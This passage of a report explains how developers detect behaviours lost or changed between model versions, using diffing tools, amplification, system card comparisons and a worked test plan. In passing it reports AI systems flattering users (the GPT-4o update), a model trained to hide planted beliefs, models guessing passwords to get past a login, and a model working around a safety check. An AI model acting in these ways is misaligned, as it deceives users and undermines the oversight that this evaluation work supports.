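The method missed the planted behaviour in a Gemma 2 model trained to assume that the user is a woman. The model made this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were likely to reveal it. When the researchers sampled 200 responses to each of those 57, both versions of the model assumed a female user less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. They still found no difference on 513 better-suited prompts picked from nearly 20,000, so no method that relies only on responses could have found the behaviour with those prompts.

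One remedy is to let the searching model write its own prompts. Researchers at Google DeepMind built agents that question both versions of a model for up to ten rounds, collecting up to five responses per prompt from each. They instruct the agents to assume that the versions are identical until they find evidence of a difference. One finding from 50 runs on Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash was that, in short stories about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only male heroes and kept naming them Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both sex and name. The agent found this diversity collapse without being told to look at names.

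The agents are better suited to consistent behaviours than to rare ones. If a model does something in 1% of its responses to a prompt, five samples will include it only about 5% of the time. The agents also had trouble working out when a behaviour occurs. In one test, the researchers made a model indent code differently whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. An agent noticed the changed indentation but didn't work out that mentions of animals triggered it. Even so, agents that could compare two versions of a model almost always did better on such subtle changes than agents that saw only one.

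### Comparing features

Kempf and colleagues also tested a method based on a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into features. The method runs all the responses through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and counts how often each feature is active in each version's text. A language model then describes the features whose frequency differs most between the versions.

The language model and the autoencoder method were about equally accurate, but the latter's descriptions were more literal. The language model reported that the newer Gemini used tables, while the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. It also described the extra mathematical notation more explicitly, but did not detect that the fine-tuned Qwen's answers had become much shorter, or that Gemma made an assumption about gender.

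Ranking features by how much their frequency changes puts rare behaviours at a disadvantage. A feature that falls from 0.5% of responses to none changes by only half a percentage point, so it ranks far below a formatting habit that rises from 5% to 11%. Ranking by ratio would favour the rare feature, but it would also move more chance differences up the list.

Researchers who have the weights of both the old and new models can compare their internal activity. One tool for this is a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that takes both models' activity on the same text, learns a single set of features for the two, and uses it to reconstruct each model's activity separately. A feature that helps to reconstruct only the old model's activity may represent something that was lost.

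Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a crosscoder with separate sections for features that two models share and features exclusive to each. The researchers used it to compare OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and found a feature, exclusive to GPT-OSS, that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they suppressed the feature, GPT-OSS tried to write out lyrics it normally withholds. When they amplified it, the model refused to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. If a later version of a model lost such a mechanism, the crosscoder could in principle show the mechanism as a feature exclusive to the old version.

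But a single comparison can produce thousands of exclusive features, few of which matter. Some may not even be exclusive. Work in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread found nearly the same number of exclusive features in both models of a pair, and the ones that researchers could interpret responded to similar contexts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests a possible reason. Fine-tuning can change the direction in which a network represents a feature, and current tools can't tell whether a feature is new or just represented differently. A feature that seems to have disappeared may therefore have a counterpart among the features listed as exclusive to the fine-tuned model.

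The crosscoder's training objective can also distort the results. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), it favours shared features over exclusive ones unless the exclusive ones are active more often. That would make a crosscoder least reliable for rare behaviours that the language model has lost.

### Comparing next-token scores on ordinary text

A model's responses show which tokens the software picked, but not the model's scores for every token. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use those scores, called logits, which the model converts into probabilities. They run both versions on ordinary web pages and calculate, for every token v after every stretch of text x,

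Δ(v, x) = new model's score − old model's score

The method keeps the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then lists the 100 tokens kept most often. About 1,000 texts are enough, with 30 positions from each. In a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the score for "cake" rose at 29,862 of 30,000 positions, although the texts had nothing to do with baking.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with Activation Difference Lens, which looks for the same kind of trace in average internal activity. They diluted the cake documents with up to twice as much unrelated text. At every dilution, a language model rated a larger share of the tokens in Diff Mining's list as relevant. An agent based on GPT-5 also guessed the subject of the training more accurately when it had that list.

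A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to believe 52 invented claims about reward models and then to hide those beliefs. One claim was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish. Diff Mining listed tokens, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language), that related to at least a third of the claims.

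That figure may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers matched tokens to claims while looking at the full list of claims. For example, they linked "math" to a claim that reward models prefer answers reassuring the user that maths can be difficult. An auditor who saw only the word could hardly guess this, though it would suggest where to look. The results also depended on the choice of text. With multilingual text, the method found words for colours, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish. With school maths problems, it found "odds", which matched a claim about probabilities.

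### Amplifying the difference

Instead of listing the differences in scores, one can exaggerate them and let the model write. The primary source for this technique is Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in 2025 by an interpretability company. At each step, the software chooses the next token using

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

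where a larger α exaggerates the change more. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 1B learned from medical advice of which 5% was bad. Asked an unrelated question about a troubled marriage, it gave a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. With α = 0.3, it did so once in 30.

Goodfire also tested OLMo 2 1B on a request for a hurtful remark. Before RLVR, the model refused in all 50,000 attempts, and afterwards it complied about once in 100. When RLVR was 5% complete, the model still refused all 50,000 times under ordinary sampling, but the amplified model complied once in 25. Amplification can therefore give an early warning, though it can't measure how common a behaviour is because it deliberately exaggerates the rate. Setting α too high also makes the text incoherent.

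The direction of amplification is crucial in a search for losses. Suppose that one token decides whether a model abstains or answers, and that training has cut abstention from 3% to 1%. Amplification multiplies the new model's odds of abstaining by (new odds/old odds)^α. With α = 3, abstention falls to about 0.035%, so the method hides the loss even better than ordinary sampling does. To bring abstentions back, the developer has to swap the models:

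amplified score = old score + α × (old score − new score)

With the same α, abstention now rises to about 47%, and anyone reading a few responses would notice it.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested this reversed direction. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write more secure code, then estimated how often it still wrote insecure code. In their main example, 2,000 ordinary attempts usually contained no failures, but 124 of 1,024 amplified attempts failed. They used the token probabilities to calculate how steeply the failure rate changes with α, then extrapolated back to the failure rates of the real models. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly counted rate, at rates as low as a few in 100,000.

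Amplification sometimes produced different failures from those of the real model. In two of the 12 cases involving longer code, the amplified failures included none of the failing programs found by direct counting. A developer who amplifies a lost behaviour may likewise see a different form of it from the one users knew.

### Checks built from altered inputs

Metamorphic testing falls between an open search and a fixed test. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output. Adding spaces, for example, should have no effect. The tester doesn't have to guess which prompts the new version will get wrong, but must still choose which changes to make.

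Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, applied this to updates of text classifiers, which assign labels rather than write responses. They used ten kinds of change to the wording of examples to compare four versions of a BERT-type model, linked by retraining, distillation and 8-bit quantization. To separate lost stability from ordinary error, they counted only the examples that both versions being compared had classified correctly before the wording was changed.

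One tool flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, 11 of them serious enough to block a release under its rules. In the clearest case, retraining raised accuracy on a test of logical inference from 46.5% to 72.6%, but the model kept its answer after the spacing changed on only 44.7% of examples, down from 69.1%. Distillation caused the most regressions, and quantization caused only one.

The same idea could apply to chat models. For instance, a model that abstains on an unanswerable question should still abstain when the question contains a typo. Alteron's results don't show how well this would work.

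### Why deletions are harder to find than additions

People can see that training has removed a behaviour only by sampling the old model on prompts where the behaviour used to appear, because the new model's responses contain nothing unusual. A behaviour that training adds does appear in the new model's responses, so anyone who uses the model enough may come across it.

Some losses show up as new behaviour, which amplification can find. OLMo 2 had almost always refused one prompt, so when it began to comply occasionally, the compliance was new. But if a model that abstained 1% of the time stops abstaining, its rate of answering rises from 99% to 100%, and there is no new kind of response for amplification to find.

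The methods also differ in where a lost behaviour would show up.

| Method | What it needs from both versions | Where a lost behaviour would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads paired answers | Responses | Among the hypotheses that favour the old version |
| Autoencoder reads the answers | Responses | Among the features more frequent in the old version's text |
| Crosscoder | Internal activity | Among the features exclusive to the old version |
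| Diff Mining | Scores for every token | Nowhere directly, unless the user swaps the versions |
| Amplification | Scores for every token | In the text, but only when amplifying towards the old version |

Diff Mining discards every token whose score fell, so it can reveal a suppressed behaviour only through other tokens whose scores rose. For example, Kocher and colleagues found that the scores of "selfies" and "photographs" had risen in a model trained never to say the word "smile". Swapping the two versions of the model in the comparison would list the suppressed tokens, but the paper doesn't report this test.

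In *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025), Kassem, Shi and colleagues report the clearest test of any of these methods on deletions. They trained three models to forget knowledge useful for making weapons, then used a crosscoder to find which other subjects the models had become worse at. The crosscoder compared each model before and after this training on 200 million tokens of general text, and a language model labelled the features that had changed. In 92% to 98% of cases, the labels agreed with the subjects in which exam scores had fallen, compared with 47% for random guesses.

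These losses covered whole academic subjects, which come up often in general text. Kassem and colleagues warn that such text may be inadequate for finding losses of rare abilities. Their separate tests on harmful behaviour provide little evidence about false alarms, because the reported scores imply that every case was a true one. In one of those tests, GPT-4o did slightly better than their method (94.1% against 92.9%) by guessing what the training would affect.

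The other evidence is indirect. Reichherzer and colleagues recovered behaviours that training had suppressed, but they had specified each one beforehand. Google DeepMind's agents found some losses by chance. For example, the original Gemma consistently mentioned that it was an AI when it gave advice in dangerous situations, but the fine-tuned version no longer did.

Researchers could start to fill this gap with models they already have. They can treat a model with a planted behaviour as the old version and the ordinary model as the new one, so that the new version lacks the behaviour. The order of the versions makes little difference to methods that compare paired answers, so a method that misses Gemma's assumption about gender has in effect missed a deletion too.

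A search for losses should begin with the old model. A developer can sample it widely, pick out its unusual responses and rerun the prompts that produced them on both the old and new models. The old model needs rerunning too because a prompt chosen for a single odd answer may never produce another. Any difference between the two models still has to exceed the churn floor.

Developers can also test how well the new version predicts the old version's unusual responses. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) compares models in a similar way, by finding the words and contexts in a fixed set of texts that one model predicts better than the other. If the texts included abstentions by the old model, the method might show that the new model now gives them a low probability, even if it never produces one in a test. But somebody has to collect enough examples first, which is hard for a behaviour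 that nobody has noticed.

### False discoveries, unreliable judges and missing versions

A wide search also produces false alarms. When Google DeepMind's researchers gave their agents two copies of the same model, the agents still reported a few differences. The researchers expect that adding a separate agent to check hypotheses would reduce the number further.

A more common problem may be that these methods report differences that are real but irrelevant. Both Kempf and colleagues' methods and Google DeepMind's agents correctly reported that the fine-tuned Gemma gave shorter and plainer answers. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* argues that comparing a fine-tuned model with its base fails to isolate the unusual differences an auditor wants to find. The loss of a minority behaviour would be harder to notice among all the changes in length and formatting.

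The judge model can also be wrong. Kempf and colleagues asked for tips on packing for Morocco and got two responses that both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women". Their judge labelled one as assuming a female user and the other as not. A second judge gave a different answer from the first about which version made the assumption more often in English. Reading a sample of the reported differences by hand can catch such errors, but there is no comparable check for differences that the method missed.

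Outsiders often can't use the more sensitive methods. A company may offer its model only through an interface that returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. A token that begins a rare behaviour will seldom be among them. Reichherzer and colleagues' method needs the probability of every possible next token from both versions of the model, and both versions must divide text into tokens in the same way.

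Every method here also depends on the old version. Hossain and colleagues' tool stores the old classifier's answers to a fixed set of inputs, so developers can make later comparisons without running it again. But stored answers don't cover prompts that nobody thought to include, and a developer can't amplify a model that no longer exists. If a company withdraws the old version before anyone notices a loss, it may be too late to establish what the model used to do.

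## What do developers check between versions, and what would a fuller check contain?

Developers compare a new version with older ones before release, but mostly on behaviours that already worry them. In 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, even though its tests and a user trial had looked good. Anthropic publishes detailed comparisons of harmful responses, over-refusal, abstention and character, but the table of contents of its September 2026 system card has no entry for variety in open-ended writing. A fuller check would start from the old version's behaviour and compare the two versions under several kinds of prompt.

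### Worse writing in GPT-5.2

In January 2026, users complained that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had promoted partly for its writing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, telling developers "I think we just screwed that up", according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering because its capacity was limited. Altman defended that choice and hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5.

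OpenAI therefore chose what to prioritise but did not want the drop in writing quality that followed. It is unclear from Altman's remarks whether the company had measured the drop before the release. The remarks also aren't evidence of diversity collapse, because the complaint was that the prose was hard to read, not that it was always the same.

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. The safety tests in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) cover disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations, health and deception, among other subjects. A model could pass all of these tests and still write badly.

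### The update that users seemed to like

In April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished the rollout on a Friday and by Sunday had recognised that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

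An increase in how often a model agrees can also be described as a loss of pushback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) doesn't report how often the model agreed or pushed back, but it explains what each check found before the launch.

| Check | What it found |
|---|---|
| Tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good results, but no test tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small share of users | The users seemed to like the new version |
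| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |

OpenAI had not explicitly told its staff testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The company gave more weight to the good metrics than to the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was also poorly suited to finding this problem. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial used the same kind of rating as one of its measures of success. If people tend to reward agreement, a model that learns from their ratings to agree more will also do well on that measure.

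OpenAI also suspects that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, caused the problem together. Small losses can add up in the same way. Suppose three changes each reduce the rate at which a model corrects mistaken users by a fifth, and the effects multiply. If the rate starts at 10%, one change lowers it to 8% and all three lower it to 5.1%. Detecting the drop to 8% takes about 3,200 responses per version, while detecting the drop to 5.1% takes about 450. Developers therefore need to test the combined model even if each change has passed its own test.

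After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

### What Anthropic's system card compares

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, contains many comparisons with earlier versions. The two names refer to the same model with different safeguards. The table shows results for this model and two predecessors on single requests in seven languages. "API" means access through Anthropic's programming interface, here without a system prompt, and claude.ai is Anthropic's chat service, which uses a system prompt.

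| Measure | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests, API | 96.94% | 96.34% | 94.67% |
| Harmless responses to harmful requests, claude.ai | 99.54% | 98.54% | 99.53% |
| Harmless requests declined, API | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0% |
| Harmless requests declined, claude.ai | 0.59% | 0.47% | 0.34% |

A fall from 96.94% to 94.67% means that the share of harmful responses rose from 3.1% to 5.3%. On claude.ai the share hardly changed. The model had become less safe by default, but it still behaved safely when given instructions to do so in the system prompt. Customers who build on the API have to supply such instructions themselves, although Anthropic also applies other safeguards that these tests did not include.

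These figures count a response as harmless if it refuses or safely redirects the user, so they are not refusal rates. Anthropic traces most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs. The model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give practical details on a related point, often while discouraging drug use. Developers who counted only refusals could have missed this change.

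Anthropic had reported a similar pattern in June. Its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models gave worse responses than their predecessors in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the claude.ai system prompt.

The September card also reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that the model has to answer from memory. It gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. The net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. If the extra answers replaced abstentions, about half of them were right, because the net score barely changed. Under the penalty formula given earlier, those answers leave the score about the same if an error loses one point and clearly lower it if an error loses three. Anthropic publishes the three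 kinds of response separately, so readers can see this change, which the net score does not show.

Anthropic checks character with an automated audit. One model conducts about 4,100 test sessions with the new version, and another scores the transcripts on several dozen traits. Mythos 5.1 scored worse than Mythos 5 on warmth and humour, and it was more inclined to discourage or moralise. The scores are averages on a scale of up to 10, and Anthropic warns that they are useful mainly for comparing models. They don't show how often a model made a joke or which kinds of joke disappeared.

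Two of the audit's scores come close to measuring variety. "Creative mastery" rates the quality of creative work, which can stay high while the ideas become more alike. "Behavior consistency" rates how similarly a model behaves across identical or similar scenarios, but a high score could reflect either reliable judgement or a narrow range of ideas. The audit also penalises excessive hedging on controversial topics. It has no corresponding score for leaving out a useful hedge, though a judge might count this as an important omission.

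Rare behaviours are harder still to compare. Anthropic acknowledges that no feasible number of audit sessions could characterise some of them well, and considers this an inherent limit of such tests. If a behaviour had a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each of the 4,100 sessions, it would have only a 34% chance of appearing in the audit at all. Anthropic did find unwanted actions, such as working around a safety check, in fewer than 0.01% of responses when it monitored its staff's use of the model. But that monitoring does not check whether useful behaviours have stopped.

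A comparison between versions also can't reveal a fault that both versions share. During training, Anthropic noticed that some tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords at a login screen. It then tested its released models on similar tasks, and every model tried to get past the login in every attempt, so comparing the newest two would have shown no change. A comparison also misses any behaviour that the old version had already lost, so developers need to keep an older reference version too.

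*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the November system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The card again has sections on harmlessness, honesty and the behavioural audit.

OpenAI's cards also compare new models with their predecessors. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI measured factual errors on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. An error rate can fall because a model answers more accurately or because it declines more questions, so readers also need the abstention rate to interpret the change. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reports that the model's reasoning is less useful for detecting misbehaviour than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

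### Why scoring responses one at a time misses a collapse

Most of the scores in these cards are averages of ratings given to each response or conversation separately. Bajaj explains that this kind of quality score can't reveal diversity collapse, because each response may still be excellent even when the responses have become too similar to one another. As diversity collapses during training, the reward rises, the KL divergence stabilises and the individual scores look good.

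The arithmetic is simple. If π(y) is the probability of response y and s(y) is its score, the average score is

Σ π(y) × s(y)

Suppose a model can write a story with any of ten plots, and a judge gives each plot 8 out of 10. The old version uses each plot 10% of the time, while the new one uses a single plot 95% of the time and splits the other 5% equally among the other nine. Both versions average 8. If the judge instead gives the new version's most common plot 8.1, the new version scores higher, so the loss of variety looks like an improvement.

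To see the difference, a tester has to compare responses with each other. The chance that two stories have different plots is

1 − Σ π(y)²

This falls from 90% in the old version to about 10% in the new one.

The argument applies to quality scores, but not to every label a single response can be given. Labelling each response as an abstention or not still reveals a drop in the abstention rate, but this works only for behaviours that somebody has named. Bajaj suggests that an automated judge can partly detect a collapse if it is instructed to assess diversity, but standard RLHF training seldom includes that instruction. This is an analysis of known failures, and Bajaj did not run a new experiment on collapse.

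### A comparison from start to finish

The following example uses invented numbers. A company wants to replace its general assistant with a new version it has trained to write better code and give shorter answers.

The testers first list 40 behaviours. Some come from the company's written specification of how the model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude. No specification mentions every habit that users value, so the testers find others by reading through 20,000 of the old version's responses, using software that groups similar ones. Before seeing any results, they write down whether the new training should change each behaviour and how large a drop would block the release. Otherwise, they would be tempted to call any loss intended.

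They then freeze the prompts, with 400 that call for each behaviour and 100 where it would be wrong, so that a model can't pass by abstaining on everything. They also freeze the system prompt, the temperature, the judge's instructions and the program that reads the answers. They need to run the old version again, because its published figures may come from different tests. Anthropic, for example, notes that its results for earlier models differ from those in previous cards because it routinely updates its tests.

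The testers run the old version twice and the new version once. The table shows the results for five behaviours. "Missing on rerun" is the churn floor, the share of prompts on which the old version showed the behaviour the first time but not the second. "Missing in new" is the same share with the new version's run in place of the old version's second run. The last column covers prompts that explicitly ask for the behaviour.

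| Behaviour | Old | New | Missing on rerun | Missing in new | On request, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains when a question has no answer | 60% | 42% | 10% | 37% | 88% → 87% |
| Adds a standard disclaimer | 35% | 12% | 15% | 70% | 97% → 96% |
| Asks a clarifying question | 20% | 20% | 25% | 75% | 95% → 95% |
| Takes the less common side of an open question | 9% | 2% | 50% | 89% | 90% → 41% |
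| Corrects a user's mistake | 81% | 79% | 10% | 11% | 93% → 93% |

The changes in the first four rows are large enough to pass even the strictest correction for testing 40 behaviours at once.

Abstention has fallen by 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5. Some of the old version's abstentions disappear even when that same version is rerun. Subtracting this share, the churn floor, from the share missing in the new version leaves 27% of the old abstentions unexplained by a rerun. The new version still abstains on request almost as often as the old one, so training has changed its default behaviour but not its ability to abstain when prompted.

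The loss of less common views is more serious. The new version rarely offers them unprompted and often fails to give them when asked. In a recognition test, it still correctly identifies which of two answers takes the less common side 90% of the time, compared with 92% for the old version. The model can evidently still tell the views apart, but it has become much less likely to express the less common one.

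A check of overall rates would have missed the change in clarifying questions. The new version asks as many as the old one, but three quarters of the old questions are gone, compared with a quarter in the rerun. When the testers sort the prompts by subject, they find that the new version asks more questions about code and fewer about travel.

The result in the fifth row doesn't rule out a fall of 5 points, the limit the testers had set, because the margin of error runs from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 2. The testers need more prompts to rule it out. Four times as many would make the margin about half as wide.

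Variety needs a separate test, in which the testers collect 20 stories for each of 40 prompts and count the different plots. The old version averages 11 plots per prompt in both runs, and the new version averages 7. When the prompt asks for several stories at once, both versions average 14.

Finally, the testers search for losses that aren't on the list. They give both versions 1,000 ordinary user prompts, have a language model compare the responses, and look first at the old version's unusual responses. In five cases the old version reported that it couldn't open a link, and the new version did so in only one of them. Five cases are too few to prove anything, so the testers write 400 new prompts with dead links. The old version reports the problem on 71% of them and the new version on 38%.

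The testers can now classify the changes and propose what to do about each.

| Change | Class | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer standard disclaimers | Intended | Keep it, since the old disclaimers were no more common on wrong answers than on right ones |
| Fewer story plots | Accepted | Release, but have the app request several stories at once |
| Clarifying questions about code instead of travel | Moved | Restore them for bookings, where a wrong guess costs money |
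| Fewer abstentions, uncommon views and warnings about dead links | Unexplained | Delay the release and look for the cause in the training data |

The company could restore many of the abstentions sooner than by retraining if it added a line to its system prompt, as Anthropic did for harmful requests on claude.ai. But this wouldn't help API customers who write their own prompts, and it would do much less for the uncommon views, which the model often doesn't express even when asked. The company therefore decides to retrain the model. Because retraining can damage other behaviours, it then has to repeat the whole comparison, and it keeps a copy of the old version for that purpose.

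### Who decides whether a loss matters

A statistical test can show that a model warns about dead links less often than before, but people have to decide whether that matters. The person responsible for the specification can say whether the change was intended. Judging the harm requires both subject experts, such as doctors when medical caveats are missing, and users who relied on the behaviour.

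Bajaj proposes that organisations set a failure budget for each use before they choose a model. Weighted by severity, a system that makes credit decisions might be allowed one failure per 1,000 requests, and an internal search tool might be allowed 20. Bajaj considers setting the budget a business and legal decision that the technical team shouldn't make alone. Failure budgets work better for lost abstentions and refusals than for lost variety, because a tenth story with the same plot isn't a failure on its own.

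A vote among users is a poor way to decide about minority behaviours. If 60% of users prefer a model without some behaviour, removing it for everyone repeats the majority rule that made the behaviour rare in training. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the GPT-4o update, that a single default can't suit 500 million weekly users. It planned to let more people test new versions before release, which should help if the testers include people who use the model in unusual ways.

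Automated judges also need checking. In Anthropic's audit, Mythos 5 scored the transcripts and helped conduct the sessions. In a separate test, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Judges can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-5.2 seemed to fail some tests on images related to self-harm, but OpenAI examined the failures by hand and found that the grader had made errors.

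### What the check costs

The illustrated comparison needs about 150,000 responses, including the old ones that the testers read to build their list. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If each prompt and each response averages 500 tokens, the responses cost about $3,600. A judge that reads 1,500 tokens and writes 100 for each response adds about $2,400. If the model also reasons for 5,000 tokens before every response, the total rises by $30,000. These are customer prices, and a developer's own costs may be lower.

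Human time is harder to reduce. Reading 100 responses from both versions for each of the 40 behaviours would take about 130 hours, at one minute per response. Writing the prompts and tracing the unexplained changes would take longer.

Checking for rarer behaviours costs much more. Detecting a fall from 0.3% to 0.1% takes 7,800 responses per version. With that many responses, three runs for each of 40 behaviours would cost about $37,000, without reasoning. For rates 30 times lower, the cost would exceed $1 million. At those rates, prompts that call for the behaviour, or the estimation methods described earlier, are more practical than ordinary sampling.

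Customers can run a much smaller check on the behaviours that matter to them. Without one, they may depend on other people to notice changes. Bajaj reports that developers using GPT-4 in March 2023 found that it followed instructions differently, although OpenAI had announced no update. Reports on a developer forum revealed the change about a week after it began, and no automatic alert had gone off. Search Engine Journal advises businesses that rely on ChatGPT for writing to retest their prompts whenever the default model changes and to keep an alternative ready. Running 400 prompts twice on an old version and once on a new one, with an automated judge, would cost about $50 at the prices above, but this is possible only while the old version is still available.
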